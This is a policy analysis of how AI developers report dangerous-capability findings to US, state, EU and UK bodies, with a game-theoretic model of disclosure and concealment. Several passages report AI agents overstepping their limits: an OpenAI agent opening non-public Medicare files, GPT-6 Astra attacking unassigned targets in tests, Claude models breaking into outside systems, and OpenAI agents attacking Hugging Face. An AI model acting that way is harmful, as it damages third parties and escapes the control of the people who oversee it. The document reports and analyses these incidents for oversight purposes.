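Before a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases an advanced AI model, it tests whether the model could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack or help somebody make a biological weapon. The developer usually sees the results first. Several public bodies with widely different powers also want to see them. Some can only run their own tests and give advice, while the European Commission can fine a developer or order a model off the market.

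In early November 2026, the main channels were these.

| Body | What it receives | Basis | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US Commerce Department) | Models, often before release and with safeguards removed | Agreement | Little since it stopped issuing reports |
| National Security Agency and partner agencies | Early access to models with advanced cyber abilities | Voluntary framework | Nothing of the classified tests |
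| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Law | Developers' own published reports |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Much the same, plus ownership details | Law, from January 2027 | Developers' own published reports |
| Illinois emergency agency and attorney general | Incident reports and a yearly audit; the agency also gets internal-use summaries | Law, from January 2027 | A redacted audit report |
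| EU AI Office | Incident reports, documents on request and full reports on model risks | Law and a code of practice | Summaries at most |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release | Agreement | What the institute chooses to publish |
| Legislatures | Letters, testimony and agencies' reports | Mostly by invitation | Usually most of it |

### Access by agreement

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, is the main civilian testing body in the United States. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes that the name is new. In May 2026, when it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements,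 so all five major American developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI said developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which show testers what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Evaluators from other agencies may join, and the agreements allow classified testing. The center therefore doesn't have to rely on a developer's claims about a model it has tested, though it does depend on the developer's willingness to provide the model.

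President Trump created a second federal channel on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up classified tests of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), an earlier plan allowed 90 days.

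The government also shares its classified assessments with developers, but only "as appropriate", so a developer may not know exactly how the NSA rated its model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides who meets it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes.

Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House still had not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore know what the order permits, but not what developers hand over under it.

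Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release and relies on developers to volunteer them. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. The White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

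Anthropic gave a different reason, saying that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Both explanations may be true, but the link between the White House's request and Anthropic's decision is an inference. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request.

The administration soon dropped the restriction, according to a Telegraph report on 11 October. The Straits Times interpreted the change as a softer stance on international safety work (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). American developers can again give AISI early access, but no law requires them to.

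CAISSI now has closer ties to the president's staff. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House to work under two presidential advisers. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says this raises concerns about the center's independence. A developer that shares a result with CAISSI's scientists should probably now assume that the White House may learn of it too, though no public evidence shows which results, if any, have reached it this way.

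### Reports required by law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

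Developers privately send two kinds of report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

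The definition of an incident is narrow, and includes only

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

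"Catastrophic" means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon is not in itself an incident. California's officials would learn of the test result from the summary published when the developer released the model. They would learn of it earlier, from a private summary, if the developer was using the model internally and had assessed that risk.

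New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's design but require incident reports sooner. Both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's act on 27 March 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers must also file a statement of their identity and ownership and help pay for the system (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*).

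Illinois sets the same 72-hour limit, with 24 hours for imminent danger, and requires internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this requirement as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which is different from checking whether its capability tests were right.

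Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the emergency agency and the attorney general. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the officials also get the redacted version, so the developer tells the state and the public the same thing about the audit.

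An incident report can be very brief in any of the three states. California's law requires four items, none of which is a set of test results: the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. IRMI lists the same four items for New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists them for Illinois.

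The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose more of what they know. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the act's threshold for "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model meets this threshold if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of such models must also report serious incidents without undue delay.

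A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers that sign it will carry out these duties. They send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model, or shortly afterwards in some cases. They can redact the report only where national security laws require it. This exception could matter for an American developer whose model the NSA has tested, because a classified result might never reach the office. The code also sets deadlines for first reports of incidents, from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

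### Penalties, sharing and powers

| Body | Cost of a false or missing report | Who else may see it | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI and the NSA | None for declining to take part; a knowing lie can be a crime | Other federal agencies | Test and advise, but not license or block |
| California | Up to $1 million per violation | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | The attorney general can sue |
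| New York | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | The public, through yearly summaries | Make rules, enforce some duties and sue |
| Illinois | Civil penalties | The public, through yearly state reports | Issue guidance and seek penalties |
| EU AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | National authorities, in confidence | Demand documents and access, order changes, restrict or withdraw a model |
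| UK AI Security Institute | No specific penalty | Depends on the agreement | Test, advise and publish |
| Legislatures | Lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime | Often everyone | Question, summon and pass laws |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the penalties under New York's law modest, which they are for companies of this size. A lawsuit or a public finding of dishonesty could harm such companies much more than the fines would.

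California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban does not specify an audience, so on its face it applies to a press release, a letter to the state and perhaps even a private briefing in London, though a court would have to decide how far it extends. The voluntary American channels have no specific penalty for false statements, but a general federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the government about something material, even in a voluntary statement.

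California's rules on sharing reports vary by type of report. The state's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. They may share whistleblower reports in the same way, but the provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, which the Office of Emergency Services must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. All three are exempt from requests under the state's public records law.

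A developer does not fully control which government bodies receive its information. SB 53 protects certain employees who take evidence of a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. The European Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have agreed to protect it.

A government can also do more than an agency's formal powers suggest. The June order expressly does not authorise any licensing or permit requirement for AI models. But Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Business Standard reports that the government also blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. CAISSI took neither action, but a developer may have both in mind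 when deciding what to tell it. Mondaq suggests that joining the "voluntary" framework may be close to compulsory in practice.

### What legislatures hear

Legislatures mostly learn about capability findings indirectly. California's lawmakers may receive incident reports if officials choose to forward them. The British committee learned from AISI's director which models the institute had tested. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the new restrictions as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The committee could learn from the letter that AISI lacked access, but AISI could not tell it what Mythos 5.1 could do.

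In August, the US Congress began asking why the federal center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of the Associated Press story. The center has no permanent director, and its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Congress can summon developers and demand documents, but it has not given the center a permanent basis in law.

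### The breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out computer tasks by itself, opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian officials made the breach public on 23 September, CNA reported in *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

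The government therefore learned of the breach between ten and forty days after OpenAI did, and the public learned of it 13 days later. These intervals do not show that anyone was hiding the breach, since OpenAI may have needed time to establish what the agent had done, and the government may have wanted to secure the website before telling the public. CNA and Business Standard do not report what OpenAI's notice contained or whether any American body received one.

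California's law, SB 53, probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. As far as is known, nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The breach would qualify only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The Illinois and New York laws were not yet in force. SB 53 also does not generally require developers to tell a foreign government that their model has entered its computers. A serious warning about what an agent can do may therefore not have to be reported, because the reporting rules are built around deaths and very large losses.

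### How OpenAI announced a critical capability

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous capabilities on its own scale, whose top level is "Critical". Reuters reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level for cyberattacks. On 1 September OpenAI said that the model had reached it, and two days later the company began releasing the model to selected customers. OpenAI gives its own account in *Path to Astra*.

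| Date (2026) | Audience | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | AISI | The results of its own tests |
| 7 August | Everyone | Astra might be at the Critical level |
| 1 September | Everyone | Astra was at the Critical level |
| September | A House of Commons committee | AISI had tested Astra |
| 28 September | Everyone | Some of AISI's results |

The two public statements were 25 days apart. The first was about what OpenAI's tests could not rule out, and the second reported a finding. An official who had to decide in August whether to prepare for a dangerous model had only a warning to act on.

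AISI's results came out 25 days after the release began. According to The Next Web, AISI found that in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for. The attack went through software that other organisations rely on and hit targets outside the assigned task. AISI tested the model before release, so it must have had some of this information earlier, but when it reached its conclusions is not public.

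Much less is known about what American agencies learned before 7 August. According to Mint, a senior official told Politico that the policy had been to test every new frontier model in the United States first. If so, American testers probably saw Astra before AISI did. This inference rests on an anonymous remark, and even if correct, it does not show what the testers found or whether OpenAI was franker with them than with the public.

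SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time the first customers received Astra. If OpenAI was already using the model internally and had assessed the risks, it also had to send California a confidential summary on the normal schedule. The content of any such summary is unknown.

### The Commission asks questions

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first binding requests for information later that month. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. A developer risks a fine if it does not answer or if it gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the information is not enough, the Commission can arrange its own evaluation and demand access to the model.

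The Commission had only just gained the power to send the requests, which would be enough to explain why they came between OpenAI's two statements about Astra. The Commission may send a request simply to check whether a developer is complying, so a request is not an accusation. Confidentiality rules protect the developers' answers, so outsiders probably won't be able to compare them with what the same companies have told the US or UK government.

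### Reasons for keeping reports private

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. These grounds cover different dangers. A report on a model's chemistry skills might contain usable instructions for a weapon, and one on its safeguards might help an attacker get around them. A description of how a company trained its model might be harmless to the public but valuable to a rival.

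Illinois accepts similar grounds for redacting audits. The European rules also protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. The June executive order promises to protect participants' intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders, but Mondaq notes that it leaves the details, including how to protect model weights, for later.

American officials also want time to act on what they learn. The White House told Politico that it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared their models with partners. That is reasonable if a model can find unknown flaws in software, since defenders need time to fix them. But it justifies a delay better than a lasting restriction, and it is a weaker reason to withhold a model from an allied institute that could help find the flaws.

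Secrecy can also keep a test useful. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, developed a 600-question chemistry test with CAISSI and keeps the questions private because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that withholding the questions makes the results more trustworthy. Scale did publish overall results for about 30 models, which does not reveal the questions.

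Most of these arguments are good reasons to withhold details, such as an attack method or a list of test questions. They are weaker reasons to withhold the fact that a model passed a threshold, which OpenAI disclosed about Astra without publishing a method. California's law makes a similar distinction by requiring developers to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The arguments also don't explain why the White House kept even the general terms of its framework private.

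Critics of CAISSI's new reporting line have a different worry, that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. América TeVé reports this as a fear, not as something that has happened. The White House official cited by CNA said the change was made because poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the government makes decisions on AI.

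## What the models say about reporting to governments

No published model appears to cover a developer that decides what to tell several government bodies with different powers. The closest models have a single regulator. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a vendor chooses how much effort to put into reducing risk, and a mandatory reporting channel raises that effort by an amount that depends on μρ, where ρ is the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a form it can use and μ measures how much enforcement the vendor then faces. A reporting duty with a narrow scope or weak follow-up has a low ρ, so it raises effort only slightly. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats regulation as a testing problem in which developers know more than the regulator does.

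Other models have more players, but the developer still doesn't choose whom to tell. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) includes commentators who investigate a developer's claims. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) is about signalling in races between developers. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), the informed party is an AI system rather than a developer, and it can speak privately to a defender or publicly, in which case an attacker also hears.

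The two-state model of Farrell and Gibbons is simple enough to apply directly. The application below is not theirs, and its numbers are only illustrative.

### A developer, an institute and a regulator

A developer has tested a new AI model and knows whether it is dangerous or safe. A testing institute can help fix problems but has no say over the release. A regulator can delay the release. Each body wants to respond correctly. The developer's gains from their correct responses are as follows.

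| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Institute responds correctly | 6 | 4 |
| Regulator responds correctly | −10 | 5 |
| Both respond correctly | −4 | 9 |

The 6 is the developer's benefit from expert help with a real problem, and the 4 is its benefit from avoiding an investigation by the institute when there is no problem. A delay lowers the developer's payoff by 10 if the AI model is dangerous and by 5 if it is safe.

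In private, the developer tells the institute the truth, because both numbers in the first row are positive. The regulator can't trust what the developer tells it, because the developer would call a dangerous AI model safe to avoid the delay. In a joint report, the developer would get −4 for admitting danger and 0 for denying it, so neither body could believe the report, which makes this a case of subversion. The developer will probably be candid with the institute but leave the regulator unable to tell dangerous AI models from safe ones. It can do this without lying, by sending the regulator the same brief report in both cases.

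If the institute passes on what it hears with probability q, candour about a dangerous AI model is worth 6 − 10q to the developer. The developer will therefore confide in the institute only if q is at most 0.6.

If the developer reports to the regulator separately, the expected penalty for calling a dangerous AI model safe must be at least 10 to keep the developer honest. In a joint report, an expected penalty of 4 is enough, because the institute's help already makes up for the other 6.

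| Arrangement | Dangers the institute learns of | Dangers the regulator learns of |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to the institute, no leaks | All | None |
| The institute passes on 60% of reports | All | 60% |
| The institute passes on more than 60% | None | None |
| Joint report, no penalty | None | None |
| Joint report, expected penalty of 4 | All | All |

The regulator can also make honesty less damaging to the developer. If its response to danger reduced the developer's payoff by 5 instead of 10, w would be (−5, 5). A joint report would then be worth 1 in the dangerous state and 9 in the safe one, and both bodies could believe it without any penalty for lying. Suppose each week of delay reduces the developer's payoff by 1. A regulator that would impose ten weeks learns nothing from a joint report, but one that could impose no more than six would get a truthful report. The limit probably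 has to be in law, because a regulator that has just learned of a danger will want the full ten weeks. The limit is also a poor choice if six weeks is too short to fix the problem.

Some of the cost of admitting danger may come from lawsuits rather than the delay. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes safe harbours, which would protect companies from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) made a similar case, warning that companies without such protection may have strong reasons to suppress information. If fear of lawsuits accounted for 4 of the 10, a safe harbour would be just enough to make the joint report honest. A separate report to the regulator would still need a penalty of 6. Lawmakers would have to protect companies that report a danger while still holding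 them responsible for the danger itself.

### When danger is good for business

Some audiences may reward a developer for appearing to have dangerous AI models. A security agency, for example, might award contracts to developers whose models have serious offensive capabilities, or argue for protecting those developers from foreign rivals. A developer would then be tempted to overstate the danger, so the agency should distrust an alarming private briefing as much as the regulator distrusts a reassuring one.

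But if the regulator and the agency receive the same report, both may be able to believe it. Suppose the agency's support is worth 12 to a developer that has the capability and 4 to one that doesn't, because the second will soon disappoint its customer. The developer's gains from telling the agency the truth are then (12, −4). Adding the gains from telling the regulator the truth, (−10, 5), gives 2 and 1. Both sums are positive, so a joint report is honest even without the institute. This effect, called mutual discipline, works only because the agency's support is worth more to a developer that has the capability. If the support were worth 8 in either case, the sums would be −2 and −3, and neither body could believe the report.

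In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's Mythos Preview had shown AI models to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence". The statement could be a sincere warning, a good advertisement or both. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the commercial tension in such warnings, since Anthropic had taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. But public warnings also reach people who want to regulate the company, and a firm that only wanted contracts could make its case to the security agencies in private.

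Anthropic has also played down danger. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a critic who blogs as thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint about a letter the company sent to Congress after Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, an explanation it later walked back. The letter doesn't contradict the June essay, because the essay is about what the company's AI models can do and the letter is about whether the company has them under control. A developer may want to look both powerful and careful. A cheap-talk model with only two states can't represent both aims, so a security agency and a regulator reading the same report might need to ask separate questions about capability and control.

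### Evidence, reputation and staff

Developers' test results are only partly cheap talk, because an institute can repeat some of the tests and a developer can show it a transcript in which an AI model writes working attack code. But no transcript can prove that a model is unable to do something. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, described how difficult it is to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

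The developer in the example would like to prove safety to the regulator. If the developer could do so, the regulator could treat a lack of proof as a sign of danger, and the developer would gain nothing by staying silent. If the developer can prove only danger, it will show its proof to the institute and withhold it from the regulator, as it did when it could only talk. A regulator could prevent this by demanding the full record of tests and assuming the worst about any that are missing.

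Developers also deal with the same agencies repeatedly. Suppose the regulator's future trust is worth 20 to the developer, and that the developer loses all of it if a lie is exposed. A one-in-five chance of exposure then has the same effect as a penalty of 4, which is enough to deter lying in a joint report. Deterring it in a separate report takes a one-in-two chance. Reputation is the weakest deterrent when the current release matters unusually much, for example to a company about to sell shares.

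When an institute leaks, it passes on what the developer told it, so leaks make candour worse for the developer. Employees who speak out can reveal the truth even if the developer lied, which reduces its gain from lying. Suppose the developer sends a joint report, and an employee with proof will warn the regulator of a concealed danger with probability s. Lying about a dangerous AI model then gives the developer a payoff of −10s, since the institute still offers no help and the regulator may delay the release anyway. Telling the truth gives it −4. A joint report is therefore honest without any penalty if s is at least 0.4.

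A company can lower s by making its staff afraid. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right about that, the dismissals have made concealment easier, whatever the reason for them.

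### Concealment or ordinary confidentiality

A developer that is pooling with a regulator sends it the same uninformative report in every state of the world, and so does a developer with a strict confidentiality rule. An observer can't tell the two apart from even a long run of these reports, but might by comparing reports to different agencies, or reports from before and after something changes.

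| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Pooling to avoid a delay | The regulator misses the conclusion as well as the method; reports become vaguer when a body gains the power to delay |
| Hazardous details | Bodies with weak security miss the same details, whatever their powers; the details come out once defenders have fixed the flaw |
| Trade secrets | The gaps concern training methods and design, and are just as large for safe AI models |
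| Different legal duties | Each body gets what its own law requires, and the gaps close when the law changes |
| Government instruction | Several developers change course together, and change back when the instruction ends |
| Real uncertainty | Early reports are vague for everyone and become firmer for everyone at about the same time |

The known episodes fit the first explanation poorly. Britain's AI Security Institute can't delay a release, so a developer that feared delay had no reason to keep a model from it. Yet Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not submit its latest model in September. The White House's request to withhold models, or Anthropic's own account of limited availability, explains this better. OpenAI told everyone at once that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level, which a developer with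 the payoffs in the example would not have done. No American agency could formally block the release, so admitting the danger probably did OpenAI much less harm than the example assumes. The European Commission can block a release, so the answers it receives would be a better place to look for pooling.

What a developer withholds is also informative. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that publishing the error profiles of systems that make decisions about people raises no legitimate worry about trade secrets or gaming. More sensitive information can often be disclosed in less detail, or through the results of validation tests. By analogy, a developer can usually say whether an AI model crossed a threshold and how broadly it was tested without revealing much to rivals or attackers, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding those facts.

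Agencies may also receive different reports by design. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* favoured tiered disclosure based on each body's security clearance and legal mandate. Such a scheme is easier to trust if the developer commits to it before seeing the results. At present, developers mostly remain free to choose what they disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer only half marks for sharing test results, because the developer promises to inform "appropriate government authorities" of certain risks but keeps discretion over what it tells them.

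Always staying silent can be safer than deciding case by case what to disclose. In one of the games in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, the AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak. It will always reveal strength, because that deters the attacker, so the attacker infers weakness from silence and launches a major attack. The defender would be better off if the system had committed to saying nothing in either case. Officials who announce which systems are protected against a new AI model's attacks could similarly reveal which ones are not.

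A reviewer who has seen both the full and the reduced version of a report can check more than any outsider, but this helps other readers only if the review covers what was left out. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the public version's redactions in its review. But when METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, it noted that the section relied heavily on non-public evidence, and said it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

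### One report, with a penalty

With a shared report, the developer can't reassure one body and confide in another. In the example, this lowers the necessary penalty from 10 to 4. If the audience includes a security agency, a shared report may remove the need for a penalty.

Without a penalty, though, the institute would lose everything it now learns if the report were shared, and the regulator would gain nothing. Findings also come in degrees, as they did when OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a critical capability. McLean showed that with three states, private reports can each convey something even when no joint report is credible. If everyone must read the same text, it can contain only what the least secure reader may see. A practical shared report would give each government body the same conclusion and put hazardous details in annexes for those with clearance.

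The size of the penalty is a serious obstacle. Suppose each unit in the example is worth $50 million, so that a delay costs the developer $500 million and the institute's help is worth $300 million. Deterring a lie would then take an expected penalty of $200 million in a joint report and $500 million in a separate one. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the largest European fine is $600 million. That would be enough for a joint report if the authorities caught at least one lie in three, but for a separate report they would have to catch at least five in six. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly matter by comparison, except through the damage to the company's reputation.

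Catching lies may be difficult. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models banks that share suspicions of money laundering, and finds that truthful reporting depends on whether the reward for accuracy exceeds the compliance and leakage costs of telling the truth. The scheme can reward accuracy because audits, subpoenas or later defaults reveal the truth regardless of what a bank reported. If only the developer's own tests would have found a danger, the truth may not come out until somebody gets hurt.

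A duty to report can also discourage testing. Suppose that without any tests the institute does nothing and the regulator allows the release. If the AI model is dangerous, a developer that tests and reports honestly to both gets −4, while one that doesn't test gets 0, so the developer prefers not to test. When it talks only to the institute, finding a danger is worth 6, so it prefers to test. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to test or a ban on releasing untested AI models.

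Anthropic (2026) proposed both duties in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would require developers to test their most capable models, use outside evaluators and disclose the results. The Decoder reports that developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell an agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. These proposals rely heavily on publication, so in effect they favour the joint report. They would work best with penalties much larger than those American states now impose.

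### A barrier and a go-between

Governments could instead forbid the institute from telling the regulator what the developer tells it. The developer would then confide in the institute, which could help fix every danger. If the alternative is a joint report that nobody believes, the ban leaves the regulator no worse off.

But a complete barrier protects the developer more than necessary, since it will still be candid at leak rates up to 0.6. Passing on six reports in ten at random would be hard to defend, because officials would be withholding the other four. A better rule would be for the institute to warn the regulator only if it can't fix the problem. If it fixes half of all dangers, the developer can expect 6 − 5 = 1 from being candid, and the regulator hears about exactly the cases that still need a delay. The rule works if the institute can fix at least 40% of dangers. But a developer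 that already knows its problem can't be fixed expects the full delay and will say nothing, so it is most likely to hide the worst dangers.

The barrier must also hold. An institute that wants dangerous AI models delayed will be tempted to tell the regulator everything, and a developer that expects this will stop confiding in the institute. A government order can also breach the barrier, so closer ties between the American testing center and the White House could make developers less frank, even if nobody misuses what they say.

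In this example, putting a trusted intermediary between the developer and both bodies couldn't tell the regulator more without giving the developer a reason to lie, even if the intermediary added false alarms. Suppose its messages lead the regulator to delay a fraction a of dangerous AI models and a fraction b of those reported as safe. A developer with a dangerous model gets 6 − 10a by telling the truth and −10b by lying, so it has no reason to lie only if a exceeds b by at most 0.6. An institute that passes on 60% of reports at random already reaches that limit. If the regulator allows releases unless it hears of a danger, a is 0.6 and b is 0. If it delays them unless it hears that they are safe, a is 1 and b is 0.4.

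So an intermediary's advantage has to come from its trustworthiness. A body that doesn't share the regulator's aims may find it easier to keep to an agreed rule. It can also pass on a conclusion without the trade secrets behind it, so the developer loses less by admitting danger. But everyone has to rely on an intermediary they can't check, and the developer and the agencies will all have reasons to pressure it.

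### Evaluators inside the company

Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2018) contrast two ways in which information comes out of an organisation: disclosure, where informed people choose what to say, and auditing, where uninformed people find out for themselves. In September 2026 the two leading American developers promised to move some way from disclosure to auditing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting outsiders examine its safety practices permanently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for his company.

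Amodei's reason was close to the problem in the example. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess both training and finished models.

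How much this helps depends on who controls what the evaluators see. If they can look at everything, they learn of a danger early, whatever the developer says. Suppose they expose half of all lies before release. The regulator then delays those releases, which halves the gain from lying, so a fine of 4 on exposure is enough to make a joint report honest. If the same lies were exposed only after release, the fine would have to be 8.

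Evaluators who see only what the developer shows them are in the institute's position. The developer has a reason to show them less if they are likely to publish, which gives them a reason to publish less if they want to keep their access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research acknowledged this pressure after investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They said that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents shaped how they drafted and redacted their findings, though nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. The investigators had planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. Skilled evaluators can evidently notice some of what is missing, since the investigators pointed out gaps in the transcripts, but they received a more complete set only on their last visit.

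The first agreements differ a good deal. The Anthropic terms below come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and the OpenAI terms come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of the company's own risk teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
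| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the company's alignment tests | Nothing to the public about models used only internally |

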